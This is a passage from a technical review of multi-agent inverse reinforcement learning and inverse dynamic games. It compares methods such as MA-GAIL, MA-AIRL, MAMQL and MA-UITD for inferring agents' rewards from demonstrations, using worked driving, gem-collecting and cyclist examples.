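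An and Du prove that an agent's choices identify the differences in payoff between its own actions, for each combination of actions by the others. They cannot be used to infer any part of the payoff that depends only on what the others do, such as any value a hunter in the earlier example places on what their partner hunts. The proof covers a simplified model in which each agent responds directly to the others' current actions with a known precision.

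An and Du tested DIML on simulated agents, with payoff rules that included road tolls, subsidies for public goods and arbitrary neural networks. DIML recovered payoff differences well, even with 300 agents, though its predictions of their joint behaviour got worse as the number of agents grew. When the rule was a toll or a subsidy, a method that was given the rule's general form did even better.

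DIML's weak point is its model of how agents learn. When An and Du gave that model the wrong settings, such as the wrong precision, DIML predicted behaviour under new learning settings very inaccurately. They had no human data, and people learn at different speeds and by different rules. DIML also attributes all behaviour to the payoff rule, so if workers turn down a well-paid task because they find it unpleasant, DIML will infer that the task pays badly.

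## Fitting rewards with neural networks

Most regret-based methods need a researcher to list in advance the features that people might care about. Such a list is hard to write for driving, where people's choices can depend on gaps, speeds, road markings and each other's hesitation. A neural network can learn the relevant features from recordings, but fitting it means solving the game again for each of thousands of candidate reward functions, because an observer can only check how well a candidate explains a recording by working out how agents with that reward would behave.

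Adversarial methods avoid this by improving the rewards and policies together in small steps. Value-based methods learn the value of each action to an agent and derive both the policy and the reward from those values. Offline methods use only the recordings, with no simulator.

### Imitation with a classifier

Song and colleagues' method, MA-GAIL (multi-agent generative adversarial imitation learning), trains a policy and a discriminator for each agent. Agent $i$'s discriminator $D_i$ estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. If $\pi_E$ stands for the demonstrators' policies and $\pi$ for the learned ones, the two sets of networks compete over

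$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Bigl[\sum_i \log D_i(s,a_i)\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_i \log\bigl(1-D_i(s,a_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The discriminators raise this quantity by classifying more accurately. The policies lower it through ordinary reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's score as the reward. The method needs a simulator to run the policies in, but doesn't need to know the simulator's equations. A researcher can also build in what they know about the agents by giving a team one shared score or giving two opponents opposite scores.

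Song and colleagues tested MA-GAIL on simple two-dimensional simulations. In one, a speaker that can't move has to tell a listener which landmark to go to. With a shared score, the MA-GAIL policies matched the demonstrators after 200 recorded episodes, while policies that directly copied the recorded actions fell well short even with 400. In another test, two-legged walkers carried a long plank over bumpy ground after training on only ten demonstrations, which were recorded on flat ground with heavier weights. The policies that directly copied actions failed 40% of the time, while the MA-GAIL policies failed 26% of the time.

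But the discriminator's score is a poor guide to what the demonstrators value. Suppose the person from the two-driver example has a precision of 1 and meets the cautious driver. Going is worth 0.8 more to her than yielding, so she goes 69% of the time. The best possible discriminator divides the demonstrator's frequency by the sum of the demonstrator's and the policy's:

| How often the policy goes | Score for going | Score for yielding |
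|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 69% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 0.76 |

Going scores higher when the policy goes less often than she does, and yielding scores higher when it goes more often, even though she still prefers to go. The score therefore moves the policy towards her frequencies. Once the policy matches them, every action scores 0.5 and the discriminator contains no information about her reward.

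### Recovering a reward from the classifier

Yu and colleagues designed MA-AIRL (multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) to keep the reward. To find the rewards that make the recorded actions most likely, they replace quantal response equilibrium (QRE) with a different model of how agents choose, because QRE defines the probability of an action only as part of a solution to a set of equations.

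In their model, the agents revise their choices in turn. Each one looks at what the others are currently doing and picks action $a_i$ with probability

$$P_i(a_i \mid a_{-i}) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\, r_i(a_i,a_{-i})\bigr)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\bigl(\beta\, r_i(a_i',a_{-i})\bigr)}.$$

Like the logit process that Aguirre Salazar and colleagues use, this process settles into a single long-run distribution, which Yu and colleagues call a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In a Markov game, they apply the same process at every step, working backwards from the last step and using the expected return instead of the payoff.

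The result can be very different from QRE. With a precision of 1, one of our two drivers goes and the other yields in 94% of meetings, both yield in 6%, and they collide about once in 47,000. In the symmetric QRE with the same precision, each driver goes 26% of the time and they collide in 6.5% of meetings. The drivers in Yu and colleagues' model respond to each other's actual choices, whereas those in QRE respond only to the probabilities of those choices. So the model suits people who can watch each other and adjust before they commit, but not people who have to choose without seeing what the others do.

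The long-run distribution usually has no simple formula, so Yu and colleagues replace the probability of each joint action with a pseudolikelihood. This multiplies together the probability of each agent's action given what the others did. The method looks for reward parameters $\omega$ that maximise

$$\sum_{t}\sum_i \log \pi_i\bigl(a_i^t \mid a_{-i}^t, s^t; \omega_i\bigr)$$

over all the recordings. With enough data, this gives the same answer as the full likelihood, provided that the demonstrators really do follow the model and the rewards lead to a single equilibrium.

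The pseudolikelihood can recover part of the first driver's reward from the 100 encounters in the previous section. The second driver yielded in 55 of them, and the first driver went in 45 of those 55. With a precision of 1, this makes going first worth about $\log(45/10) \approx 1.5$ to her, fairly close to the true 2. The encounters still set no upper limit on the penalty for a collision. A fitted network would return a finite penalty only because Yu and colleagues discourage large parameters.

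For long interactions, even these conditional probabilities are hard to compute, since they depend on every path the game could take. MA-AIRL approximates them by adversarial training with a special discriminator,

$$D_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\exp(f_i) + q_i(a_i \mid s)},$$

where $q_i$ is the current policy's probability of the action and $f_i$ is a neural network. Because the formula already includes the policy, $f_i$ does not have to fade as the policy improves. When the policy matches the person who goes 69% of the time, $D_i$ is 0.5 for both actions, as in MA-GAIL. But this now requires $f_i$ to equal $\log 0.69$ for going and $\log 0.31$ for yielding, and the difference between these is her true preference of 0.8.

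In a longer game, $f_i$ approximates how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state, including its later consequences. To separate the immediate reward from those consequences, Yu and colleagues write

$$f_i(s,a,s') = g_i(s,a) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s).$$

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. $h_i$ is meant to absorb the value of future states, leaving the reward in $g_i$. This works for single agents under certain assumptions. But in general $g_i$ can absorb some of the shaping itself, because it also depends on the action, which affects the next state.

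Training repeats the following steps, usually starting from policies that copy the recorded actions:

1. Run the current policies in the simulator.
2. Draw states and actions from these runs and from the demonstrations.
3. Adjust each agent's $g_i$ and $h_i$ so that its discriminator classifies them more accurately.
4. Improve each policy by reinforcement learning, using either $g_i$ or $\log D_i - \log(1-D_i)$ as the reward.

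The method returns a policy and a reward function $g_i$ for each agent. In the version that Yu and colleagues list, $g_i$ takes only the state and the agent's own action. For two drivers who meet once, this brings back the problem of averaging, because the 0.8 is an average of −10 for a collision and 2 for a clear road, weighted by how often each happens with the cautious driver. The problem is smaller when the state includes everyone's position, since $g_i$ can then depend on how close the others are.

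Yu and colleagues compared the two methods in 2019 on three two-dimensional simulations of the same kind, using 200 episodes of 50 steps. The demonstrators were programs trained on the true rewards, not people. In the competitive task, one agent tried to reach a target while another tried to keep it away. The average Pearson correlation between inferred and true rewards, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, was 0.694 for MA-AIRL and 0.445 for MA-GAIL. The inferred rewards therefore account for about half of the variation in the true rewards with MA-AIRL and about a fifth with MA-GAIL (the squares of the correlations). In a task where three agents had to cover three landmarks, MA-GAIL's correlation started high and dropped sharply during training, as expected from the argument about its discriminator.

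The policies themselves were harder to tell apart. On the speaker and listener task, MA-AIRL scored −12.73, MA-GAIL −12.81 and the demonstrators −12.71. A researcher who looked only at policy performance would have had little reason to suspect that one reward was much better than the other.

### Adversarial training in traffic

Adversarial training becomes less stable as more agents take part. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this instability to the discriminator scoring interactions that the agent isn't part of. If a simulated car drives realistically while two cars near it crash into each other, a discriminator that scores the whole scene will give the well-driven car a low score, because real recordings rarely contain such crashes. The problem grows quickly with traffic. A car with ten neighbours belongs to ten pairs, but the neighbours form another 45 pairs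 among themselves.

Guo and colleagues therefore score only how each car drives relative to the road and to each neighbour separately. They tested this on Waymo's recordings of real traffic, with up to 128 drivers, cyclists and pedestrians in a scene. Training stayed stable with the separate scores, whereas a standard discriminator gave more erratic scores and less realistic simulations as it took in more neighbours. Their method reached 0.789 on a composite measure of realism, compared with 0.784 for a model that only copied recorded movements. On the part of that measure that concerns collisions, it reached 0.984, compared with 0.967.

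The method only imitates the people in these recordings, so its scores measure how realistic a movement looks, not how much a driver values it. During training, Guo and colleagues also add a share of nearby cars' scores to each car's own, because this makes the whole scene more realistic. The shared scores are therefore not evidence about whether real drivers care about one another.

### Learning averaged action values

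Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, avoid the contest between policy and discriminator. Their method, MAMQL, learns a single function for each agent, the expected return of each of its actions averaged over what the others might do:

$$\bar{Q}_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\bigl[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\bigr].$$

The agent then chooses actions by the logit rule, as in QRE. This function therefore determines the policy, and it also implies an average reward for each action, because the return from an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

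$$\bar{r}_i(s,a_i) = \bar{Q}_i(s,a_i) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V_i(s')\bigr].$$

Training adjusts $\bar{Q}_i$ to raise the implied rewards of the actions the demonstrators took, while holding down the value of states in general. Without the second part, the method could raise the value of every state. The benefit from raising a reward also shrinks as the reward grows, which keeps rewards from increasing without limit. The method minimises one loss for each agent, so the policy's reward no longer depends on a classifier that changes along with the policy.

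A further step fits a reward for each joint action, $r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$, whose average over the others' actions matches $\bar{r}_i$. Many rewards have the same average, so the method uses an extra penalty to choose one. The person's average reward for going when facing the pushy driver was −8.8. If the penalty favours small squared rewards, the method infers about −9.7 for a collision and −1.1 for going when the way is clear, while the true values are −10 and 2. With the inferred rewards, she would yield even to the cautious driver.

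Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL on three simulations with programs as demonstrators. One was Gems, a grid where two agents can each collect gems of their own colour or meet to collect more valuable purple ones. In Overcooked, two cooks make soup together, and in the third simulation four cars cross a junction. Average returns were:

| | Gems | Overcooked | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
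| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL needed between 4,000 and 13,000 simulated episodes to converge, compared with 100,000 for MA-AIRL. In principle it can learn from recordings alone, but Haynam and colleagues got better results by also running the policies in a simulator. MAMQL works only with a fixed list of actions, such as "speed up" and "slow down", not a continuous range.

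### Working from recordings alone

Some interactions have no realistic simulator. *MA-UITD* (October 2026) presents a method for such cases, including recordings of foraging mice. It assumes that an agent's reward depends on the state it reaches, and represents this reward as a weighted sum of features:

$$r_i(s') = \Phi(s')^\top w_i.$$

A neural network learns the features $\Phi$, which all the agents share, but each agent has its own weights $w_i$. The reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, which rules out most potential-based shaping, since a shaping bonus also depends on the state the agent left. This also rules out some real preferences, such as a dislike of effort, unless the state records how the agent got there.

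For each action, a second network estimates how much of each feature the agent can expect in the future, with later amounts discounted. The paper calls these estimates, written $\bar{\Psi}_i(s,a_i)$, belief-conditioned successor features because they average over what the agent expects others to do. The value of an action is $\bar{\Psi}_i(s,a_i)^\top w_i$, and the agent chooses by the logit rule.

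This separates what an agent wants from what it expects. Suppose an agent in Gems values a purple gem at 6 and one of its own at 1. If it heads for its own gem, it expects to collect 0.9 of one, worth 0.9. If it heads for a purple gem, it expects to collect 0.5 of one when its partner is likely to come, worth 3, but only 0.1 when its partner is unlikely to come, worth 0.6. So the agent switches from purple gems to its own when its expectations change, though its weights stay the same.

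Training uses two losses. The contrastive loss compares the recorded action $a_i^+$ with $K$ alternatives $a_{i,k}^-$ and rewards the network for giving the recorded action the higher value:

$$-\log\frac{\exp\bigl(\bar{\Psi}_i(s,a_i^+)^\top w_i\bigr)}{\exp\bigl(\bar{\Psi}_i(s,a_i^+)^\top w_i\bigr)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\bigl(\bar{\Psi}_i(s,a_{i,k}^-)^\top w_i\bigr)}.$$

The method samples continuous actions to avoid adding up the values of infinitely many of them. When there are only a few possible actions, it uses them all.

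On its own, the contrastive loss would produce a good copy of the behaviour but no meaningful reward. The temporal-consistency loss connects the two by requiring that the features an agent expects now match those in the next state plus those it expects from there:

$$\Bigl\lVert \bar{\Psi}_i(s_t,a_{i,t}) - \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma\,\bar{\Psi}_i(s_{t+1},a_{i,t+1})\Bigr\rVert^2.$$

The recordings supply everything in this expression except the networks. The recorded next states reflect how the world responds and what the other agents did, so the method needs no model of either. This assumes each agent correctly anticipated how the others would behave. After training, the observer can compute the reward of any state directly from $\Phi$ and $w_i$.

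For continuous actions, the method takes its alternatives from what the same agent did at other moments. Judging by the equations, the contrastive loss then measures how much more often an agent takes an action in this state than it does in general. The inferred reward could therefore miss a preference that the agent shows equally in every state. If a driver keeps a steady speed 80% of the time whatever the situation, steady speed will be equally common among the recorded actions and the alternatives, so minimising the loss does not raise its reward.

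### The Gems comparison

*MA-UITD* compares all three reward-inference methods on a modified version of Gems, in which collecting a purple gem ends the episode. Half the demonstrations came from pairs of programs that always cooperated and half from pairs that always competed. With discrete actions, the results were:

| | Average return | Share of purple gems among those collected | Correlation with true reward |
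|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 3.581 | 50% | |
| MA-UITD | 2.953 | 45% | 0.711 |
| MAMQL | 2.587 | 51% | 0.142 |
| MA-AIRL | 0.516 | 0% | 0.230 |

The gap in returns between MA-UITD and MAMQL is inconclusive, because there were only three training runs and MAMQL's returns varied by more than the gap. The difference between their inferred rewards is much clearer. MAMQL's inferred reward was less accurate than MA-AIRL's, although MAMQL's policies earned five times as much. This is possible because MAMQL derives its policies from its action values and reconstructs the reward afterwards.

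Agents trained with MA-AIRL never collected a purple gem. The method's theory assumes that all the demonstrations come from one equilibrium, but these came from two. As in the stag hunt, heading for a purple gem in Gems is worthwhile only if the partner does the same, so both cooperating and competing can be stable. The other two methods reproduced a mixture, but they also assume that one set of policies produced all the data. These methods don't allow for an agent having learned whether its partner is the cooperative kind.

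Each new method has also performed best in the comparison that its own designers ran. MAMQL earned 90% of the demonstrators' return in Haynam and colleagues' version of Gems but 72% in this one. The difference may come partly from the rules and partly from how much effort went into tuning each method.

With continuous actions, MA-UITD's policies earned 3.983, 19% more than the demonstrators' 3.337. *MA-UITD* describes this as matching the demonstrators, but a perfect copy would have earned the same as they did. The demonstrators' average is easy to beat because half of them competed, and a purple gem is worth six times as much as any other. A policy can outscore them by departing from their behaviour and cooperating in more than half of its episodes.

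A higher score would be welcome if the aim were to collect gems. It might mean that the method recovered the reward well and the policies pursued it more effectively than the demonstrators did, although the correlation with the true reward was only about 0.65. But an observer who used these policies to predict the demonstrators would probably expect too much cooperation. That mistake could be dangerous in a machine that has to predict people, because it might predict that a driver will give way when the driver has no intention of doing so. Comparing how often the policies and the demonstrators choose each action in the same situation would be a better test than comparing their returns.

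In the other two tasks with continuous actions, MA-UITD's policies did worse than the demonstrators. The gap was small when two agents had to cover two landmarks (−36.8 against −33.3) but large for an agent trying to keep another from its target (−2.29 against −0.06).

### Using symmetry to need fewer demonstrations

Recordings are hard to collect, so *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025) rotates and reflects each one to get more training data from it. If robots on an open floor would act the same way after the whole scene is turned by 90 degrees, a recording of them is also evidence of how they would act in the turned scene. Four rotations and four reflections give eight versions of each recording. The discriminator trains on the transformed versions of both the demonstrations and the policies' own behaviour, and the rest of MA-GAIL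 or MA-AIRL stays the same.

They tested this on a task where ten agents have to gather at one place, using 300 demonstrations. Ordinary MA-AIRL scored −47.4, the version with symmetry −23.1 and the demonstrators −19.9. The advantage held with five to 20 agents. Five wheeled robots travelled 13% less distance before gathering when they used the policies learned with symmetry.

Tian and colleagues also prove that using symmetry can't increase the worst-case error in the inferred reward, as long as the symmetry is real and all the agents share one reward. Real traffic is less symmetrical than a bare floor. For example, a mirror image of British traffic shows everyone driving on the right, and a method that treated it as real data would infer that British drivers have no preference for either side. Symmetry also can't make up for observing a person with too few kinds of opponent.

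### Choosing between the designs

| | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a usable reward | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulator | Needed | Needed | Used in the tests | Not needed |
| Continuous actions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Demonstrations in its own tests | 10–400 episodes | 200 episodes | 500–70,000 steps | 500–4,000 episodes |
| Most agents in the tests described here | 20 | 20 | 4 | 2 |

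The need for a simulator is a bigger obstacle for some interactions than for others. A driving simulator only has to reproduce roads and the way vehicles move, because the learned policies play all the drivers. Running those policies also exposes their mistakes. A policy that drifts slightly out of its lane ends up in situations that no careful driver recorded, and adversarial training can correct it there. An offline method doesn't run its policies during training, so it has no data on where they would lead. But nobody can write a faithful simulator of mice, or of people negotiating face to face, and for these an offline method may be the only option.

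Training without an inner loop is also becoming more common for single agents. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first recovers action values from recordings, then extracts the reward. On robot-control tasks, this method was two to three times faster than the fastest alternatives, and its rewards were at least as good.

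Avoiding adversarial training makes results more stable, but the evidence comes from small groups. MA-UITD's share of purple gems varied by 1.4 percentage points between training runs and MAMQL's by 10.7. Averaging over joint actions is harder in larger groups because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Both methods avoid the full calculation by using the other agents' recorded actions as a sample, but with more agents, they need more recordings for these samples to represent the average well.

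All four methods are least reliable in situations the demonstrators avoided. *MA-UITD* warns that rewards in states with little data depend mostly on the network's design and the penalties used in training.

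## Inferring the goals of moving agents from their paths

Neural-network methods need many recordings because they have to learn both which features people care about and how much they care about each. For cars, pedestrians and robots, a researcher can write down much of this in advance. The laws of motion are known, and most people on a road want to make progress, avoid effort and keep clear of others, though they weigh these goals differently. An inverse dynamic game is the problem of inferring these weights from people's paths. There are so few unknowns that an observer can start to estimate them within seconds of meeting someone.

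### The forward problem

Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, describe a car by its position, heading and speed. At each time step, its driver chooses a turn rate and an acceleration. Driver $i$ minimises a total cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

$$J_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k} w_{i,k}\, g_k(\mathbf{x}_t, \mathbf{u}_t).$$

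Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the state of all the cars, $\mathbf{u}_t$ is what their drivers do, and $w_{i,k}$ is the weight driver $i$ gives to feature $g_k$. One feature is the distance from the driver's goal near the end of the trip. Another rises steeply as the cars get close to each other. The other three are the squares of the speed, turn rate and acceleration.

*Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora, 2022) also imposes hard limits, such as a minimum distance between two agents, so the paths open to one agent depend on the path the other takes. A Nash equilibrium under such shared limits is called a generalized Nash equilibrium.

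Finding an exact equilibrium is usually too hard to compute, so researchers look for a local equilibrium, in which no agent can increase its reward by slightly changing its own path. When two pedestrians walk towards each other, both can step to their left or both to their right. Each pattern is a local equilibrium, because a slight change by either person brings them closer together. A local equilibrium can also leave an agent on a poor path. For example, a person taking the long way round a pillar can't find the short way by making small changes.

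In a local equilibrium, the slope of each agent's cost with respect to its own path is zero, once we allow for the laws of motion and the hard limits. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The conditions for all the agents form a single system of equations, $\mathbf{G}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u},\mathbf{m};\mathbf{w}) = 0$, plus inequalities for any hard limits. The multipliers $\mathbf{m}$ measure how much each constraint raises an agent's cost. A collision limit's multiplier is zero unless the agents are exactly at the limit. Some paths satisfy the conditions without being equilibria, so a careful researcher checks the solution afterwards.

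Peters and colleagues use open-loop equilibria, as do Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora. In an open-loop equilibrium, each agent commits to a whole path at the start. In a feedback equilibrium, each agent has a policy that gives an action for every state, so a driver who considers edging forward takes into account that the other driver would brake in response. Open-loop models become more realistic when agents keep replanning as they move.

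### Two cyclists

Suppose two cyclists are on a path too narrow for overtaking. The woman behind starts at 0 m and would like to reach 12 m in the next few seconds. The man in front starts at 2 m and would like to reach 10 m. Both prefer a gap of 4 m. If she ends up at $x$ and he ends up at $y$, their costs are

$$J_{\text{rear}} = (x-12)^2 + x^2 + w\,(y-x-4)^2,$$

$$J_{\text{front}} = (y-10)^2 + (y-2)^2 + (y-x-4)^2.$$

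The three terms stand for progress, effort and spacing. The observer knows everything except $w$, the weight she gives to spacing. Doubling all three of her weights wouldn't change her behaviour, so the observer has to fix one of them. This is a linear-quadratic game, because positions change linearly with what the cyclists do and the costs are quadratic.

Setting the slope of each person's cost to zero gives

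$$2x-12 = w\,(y-x-4), \qquad 2y-12 = -(y-x-4),$$

and solving the two equations together gives

$$x = 2+\frac{12}{3+w}, \qquad y = 6+\frac{4}{3+w}.$$

The more she cares about spacing, the further back she stays, so he doesn't need to go as far forward to keep a comfortable gap.

Let the true $w$ be 5, so that she stops at 3.5 m and he stops at 6.5 m, but a noisy sensor records 3.7 m and 6.4 m. Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora's approach is to repeat four steps:

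1. Solve the equilibrium conditions for the current guess of $w$.
2. Compare the predicted positions with the recorded ones.
3. Differentiate the equilibrium conditions to find how the predictions would shift if $w$ changed.
4. Update the guess to reduce the error.

If the first guess is 1, the predicted positions are 5 m and 7 m, which are both too far forward. Differentiating the two equations shows that, for small changes in $w$, her position falls by 0.75 m and his by 0.25 m per unit increase. The least-squares update raises the guess to 2.8. Further rounds give 3.97, 4.26 and finally 4.27. The method is the same for a longer path, but there are more equations.

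A quicker method is to put the recorded positions into her equation. This gives $-4.6 = -1.3w$, so $w$ is about 3.5. This avoids solving for an equilibrium, but it treats the recorded positions as exact. If both positions have small random errors of the same typical size, the typical error in $w$ is about 1.7 times as large as with the equilibrium fit.

The equilibrium fit does better because his position is also evidence about hers. If the sensor had missed her, his position of 6.5 m would still imply that $w$ is 5. The quicker method can't estimate $w$ without her position.

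### Fitting the path or the equations

Peters and colleagues' 2021 paper and its extension, by Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, search for the weights and the true paths together. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the noisy record, they solve

$$\max_{\mathbf{w},\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u},\mathbf{m}}\; p(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{G}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u},\mathbf{m};\mathbf{w})=0.$$

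The method chooses the weights whose equilibrium paths make the recorded observations most likely. It doesn't solve a complete game for each guess at the weights, because the paths only have to satisfy the equilibrium conditions by the end of the search.

Residual methods correspond to the quicker calculation for the cyclists. They keep the recorded paths fixed and choose the weights that bring $\mathbf{G}$ as close to zero as possible. If the cost is a weighted sum of features, this problem is convex and splits into a separate problem for each agent. But residual methods require every state and action. Cameras record positions, and calculating accelerations from them magnifies the noise. With typical errors of 10 cm in positions recorded every tenth of a second, the calculated accelerations would be off by about 24 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of gravity, unless the observer smoothed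 the path first.

Peters and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated 25-second encounter between two cars. They generated 880 noisy records, 40 at each of 22 noise levels, and smoothed them before applying the residual method. Without noise, both methods recovered the weights reliably. As noise increased, the residual method deteriorated much faster. For 104 of the 880 records, it returned weights for which the researchers could not compute an equilibrium. This number rose to 218 when the records left out the cars' speeds. The joint method had no such failures with or without the speeds.

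The joint method had an even larger advantage when only the start of an encounter had been observed. Given the first five of the 25 time steps, it predicted the next ten steps better than the residual method did given 15. In one example, a driver turned left early to avoid a car that would come close later. The joint method included the coming steps in its equations, so it could account for the turn with a modest dislike of being close to others. The residual method used only the recorded steps, during which the cars were still far apart, so it inferred an extreme dislike and predicted that the cars would quickly drive away from each other.

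The joint method is slower, and its problem isn't convex even for a linear-quadratic game, because the unknown weights multiply the unknown states. A search can therefore stop at a local optimum. Peters and colleagues reduce this risk by starting the search from a smoothed version of the record. They generated all the test data from the same kind of equilibrium that both methods assume, so the comparison tests how the methods handle noise but not how well they would work on data from people.

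Even with perfect recordings, the weights may not be identifiable. *Inverse Linear—Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (Günther, Thömmes and colleagues, 2025) studies linear-quadratic games in which every entry of the cost matrices is unknown. Its method can identify the costs up to scale only if each agent's actions directly affect every part of the state. A car doesn't meet this condition, since the pedals change its speed directly but its position only through its speed. Restricting the cost to a few features can make up for this, but the result then depends on choosing the right features.

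### Allowing for noisy choices

The models so far put all the noise in the sensors, but drivers also vary in what they do. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) brought maximum-entropy methods to dynamic games. Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, extend the logit form of quantal response equilibrium (QRE) to continuous movement. In their model, the probability density of an action falls exponentially as its expected cost from then on rises. They prove that this is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium in which each agent also gets a bonus for being unpredictable. They fix the choice precision at 1, so larger weights can mean either stronger preferences or fewer errors.

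In linear-quadratic games with normally distributed disturbances, the policies can be computed exactly. Each agent's action follows a normal distribution, which is wider when mistakes reduce the agent's reward less. For other games, the method approximates the game around a trial path as linear-quadratic, solves the approximation, moves the path towards the solution and repeats.

The method infers the weights by comparing the average features of simulated and recorded paths. If the simulated drivers accelerate harder than the recorded ones, it raises their weight on acceleration. Changing one agent's weights changes how all the agents behave, so the method has to solve the game again before it updates the next agent.

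Mehr and colleagues first tested this on two or three simulated agents crossing an open space, using 200 recorded paths. They compared it with a single-agent method that treats the other agents as moving obstacles. The game-based method was much more accurate at reproducing how close the agents came to one another, but with three agents, the single-agent method was better at reproducing their effort in one of the two tasks.

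They then used 87 real merges from one motorway on-ramp in China. In each, one car merged between a leading car and a following car. The method inferred nine weights for the merging driver and nine for the following driver, and treated the leading car as an obstacle. It predicted positions over five seconds more accurately than the single-agent method, and about as well as the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following the car ahead, which the researchers had fitted to the same merges. On averages over the whole merge, the results were mixed:

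| | Recorded | Game-based method | Intelligent driver model | Single-agent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of merging car (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.88 | 2.95 |
| Speed of following car (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Distance between the two (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 6.84 | 7.01 |

The game-based method was the most accurate on both speeds but the least accurate on the distance between the two drivers it modelled as interacting. It overestimated that distance by 1.3 m, which is more dangerous than an underestimate if a car relies on the prediction. Mehr and colleagues don't describe a separate set of merges for testing, so these figures may overstate the accuracy of all three methods.

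### Estimating during the encounter

*LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) estimates each driver's weights during the interaction, because weights fitted to past recordings describe drivers in general rather than the particular driver a car meets at a junction. The method represents its current estimate as a normal distribution and picks a handful of guesses spread across it. It solves one game for each guess to predict where every agent will be at the next step. When the next measurement arrives, the distribution shifts towards the guesses that predicted it best. With three agents, the method updates 40 times a second, including the time the robot takes to plan its own path.

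A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can describe another driver poorly. If a driver is equally likely to cut in or give way, the average of the two is a driver who does neither. The same problem arises when one set of weights has several equilibria. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest using a mixture of normal distributions instead. They also assume that the other agents know everyone's true objectives, although they relaxed this in their experiments by giving the simulated agents noisy estimates.

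In *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026) study differential games, which are dynamic games in continuous time. They represent an agent's cost, and its expected future cost, as weighted sums of known features. The conditions for a feedback equilibrium are then linear in the unknown weights, so they can update the belief with a short formula after each measurement, without solving a game or storing earlier measurements. Like other residual methods, this one requires measurements of the full state and both agents' actions.

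In a simulated linear-quadratic game, they used the first 30 measurements, covering about 0.3 seconds, to predict one player's behaviour over six seconds. They drew 10,000 sets of weights from the belief, simulated a path for each set and built an envelope around all the paths. This guaranteed, with 99% confidence, that new paths drawn from the same belief would leave the envelope at most 5.31% of the time.

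This guarantee doesn't cover what the other player does. If the features are wrong, a real person could leave the envelope every time. The early predictions were also better because the researchers based the starting belief on the same distribution from which they had drawn the true costs, and nobody has such a good starting point with a stranger.

### Planning with inferred weights

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, use a neural network to choose each agent's weights on reaching a goal, avoiding others, staying in lane and saving effort. The network bases these weights on the last second of everyone's movement and, where available, a map. They trained it on 500 demonstrations, each compared with 30 alternative paths from the same starting point. A planner then uses the weights to compute a feedback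 equilibrium. It also keeps each agent near a reference policy, more tightly when other agents or obstacles are close.

They ran 50 simulated trials of each task, with these numbers of collisions:

| | Their method | Same type of game, fixed pull towards the reference policy | Peters and colleagues' open-loop method | Predict first, then plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents swapping places | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
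| 4 agents swapping places | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 20 agents swapping places | 4 | 7 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 cars at a motorway merge | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The last method plans around everyone else by predicting that they will keep a constant velocity. With two agents, it did as well as the game-based methods. Its disadvantage was clearest in the merge and with 20 agents, where people have to respond to one another. The differences between the first two columns are too small to show that one method is safer.

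Some of the other results are hard to interpret. The text describes 500 trials in which agents swapped places without colliding, but the results table lists two collisions in 50 trials with four agents. The errors in the inferred weights go up to 6.51, although the formula given for them can't exceed 2. The collision counts and paths are therefore better evidence for the method than its claimed recovery of the true weights.

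A game solver produced the demonstrations used in the simulations. Liu, Niu and colleagues also trained the method on paths that people had steered with a joystick, then tested it on two small wheeled robots and a person. Each planning step took 35 milliseconds on average, within the 100 milliseconds available.

### Hard limits and missing reasons

A person at a hard limit reveals less about what they value. Suppose the cyclists must stay at least 3 m apart, and the observer sees them exactly 3 m apart, at 3.5 m and 6.5 m. A cyclist may be there because $w$ is 5 and she likes the space, or she may not care about spacing and just be obeying the rule. Any $w$ from 0 to 5 fits these positions.

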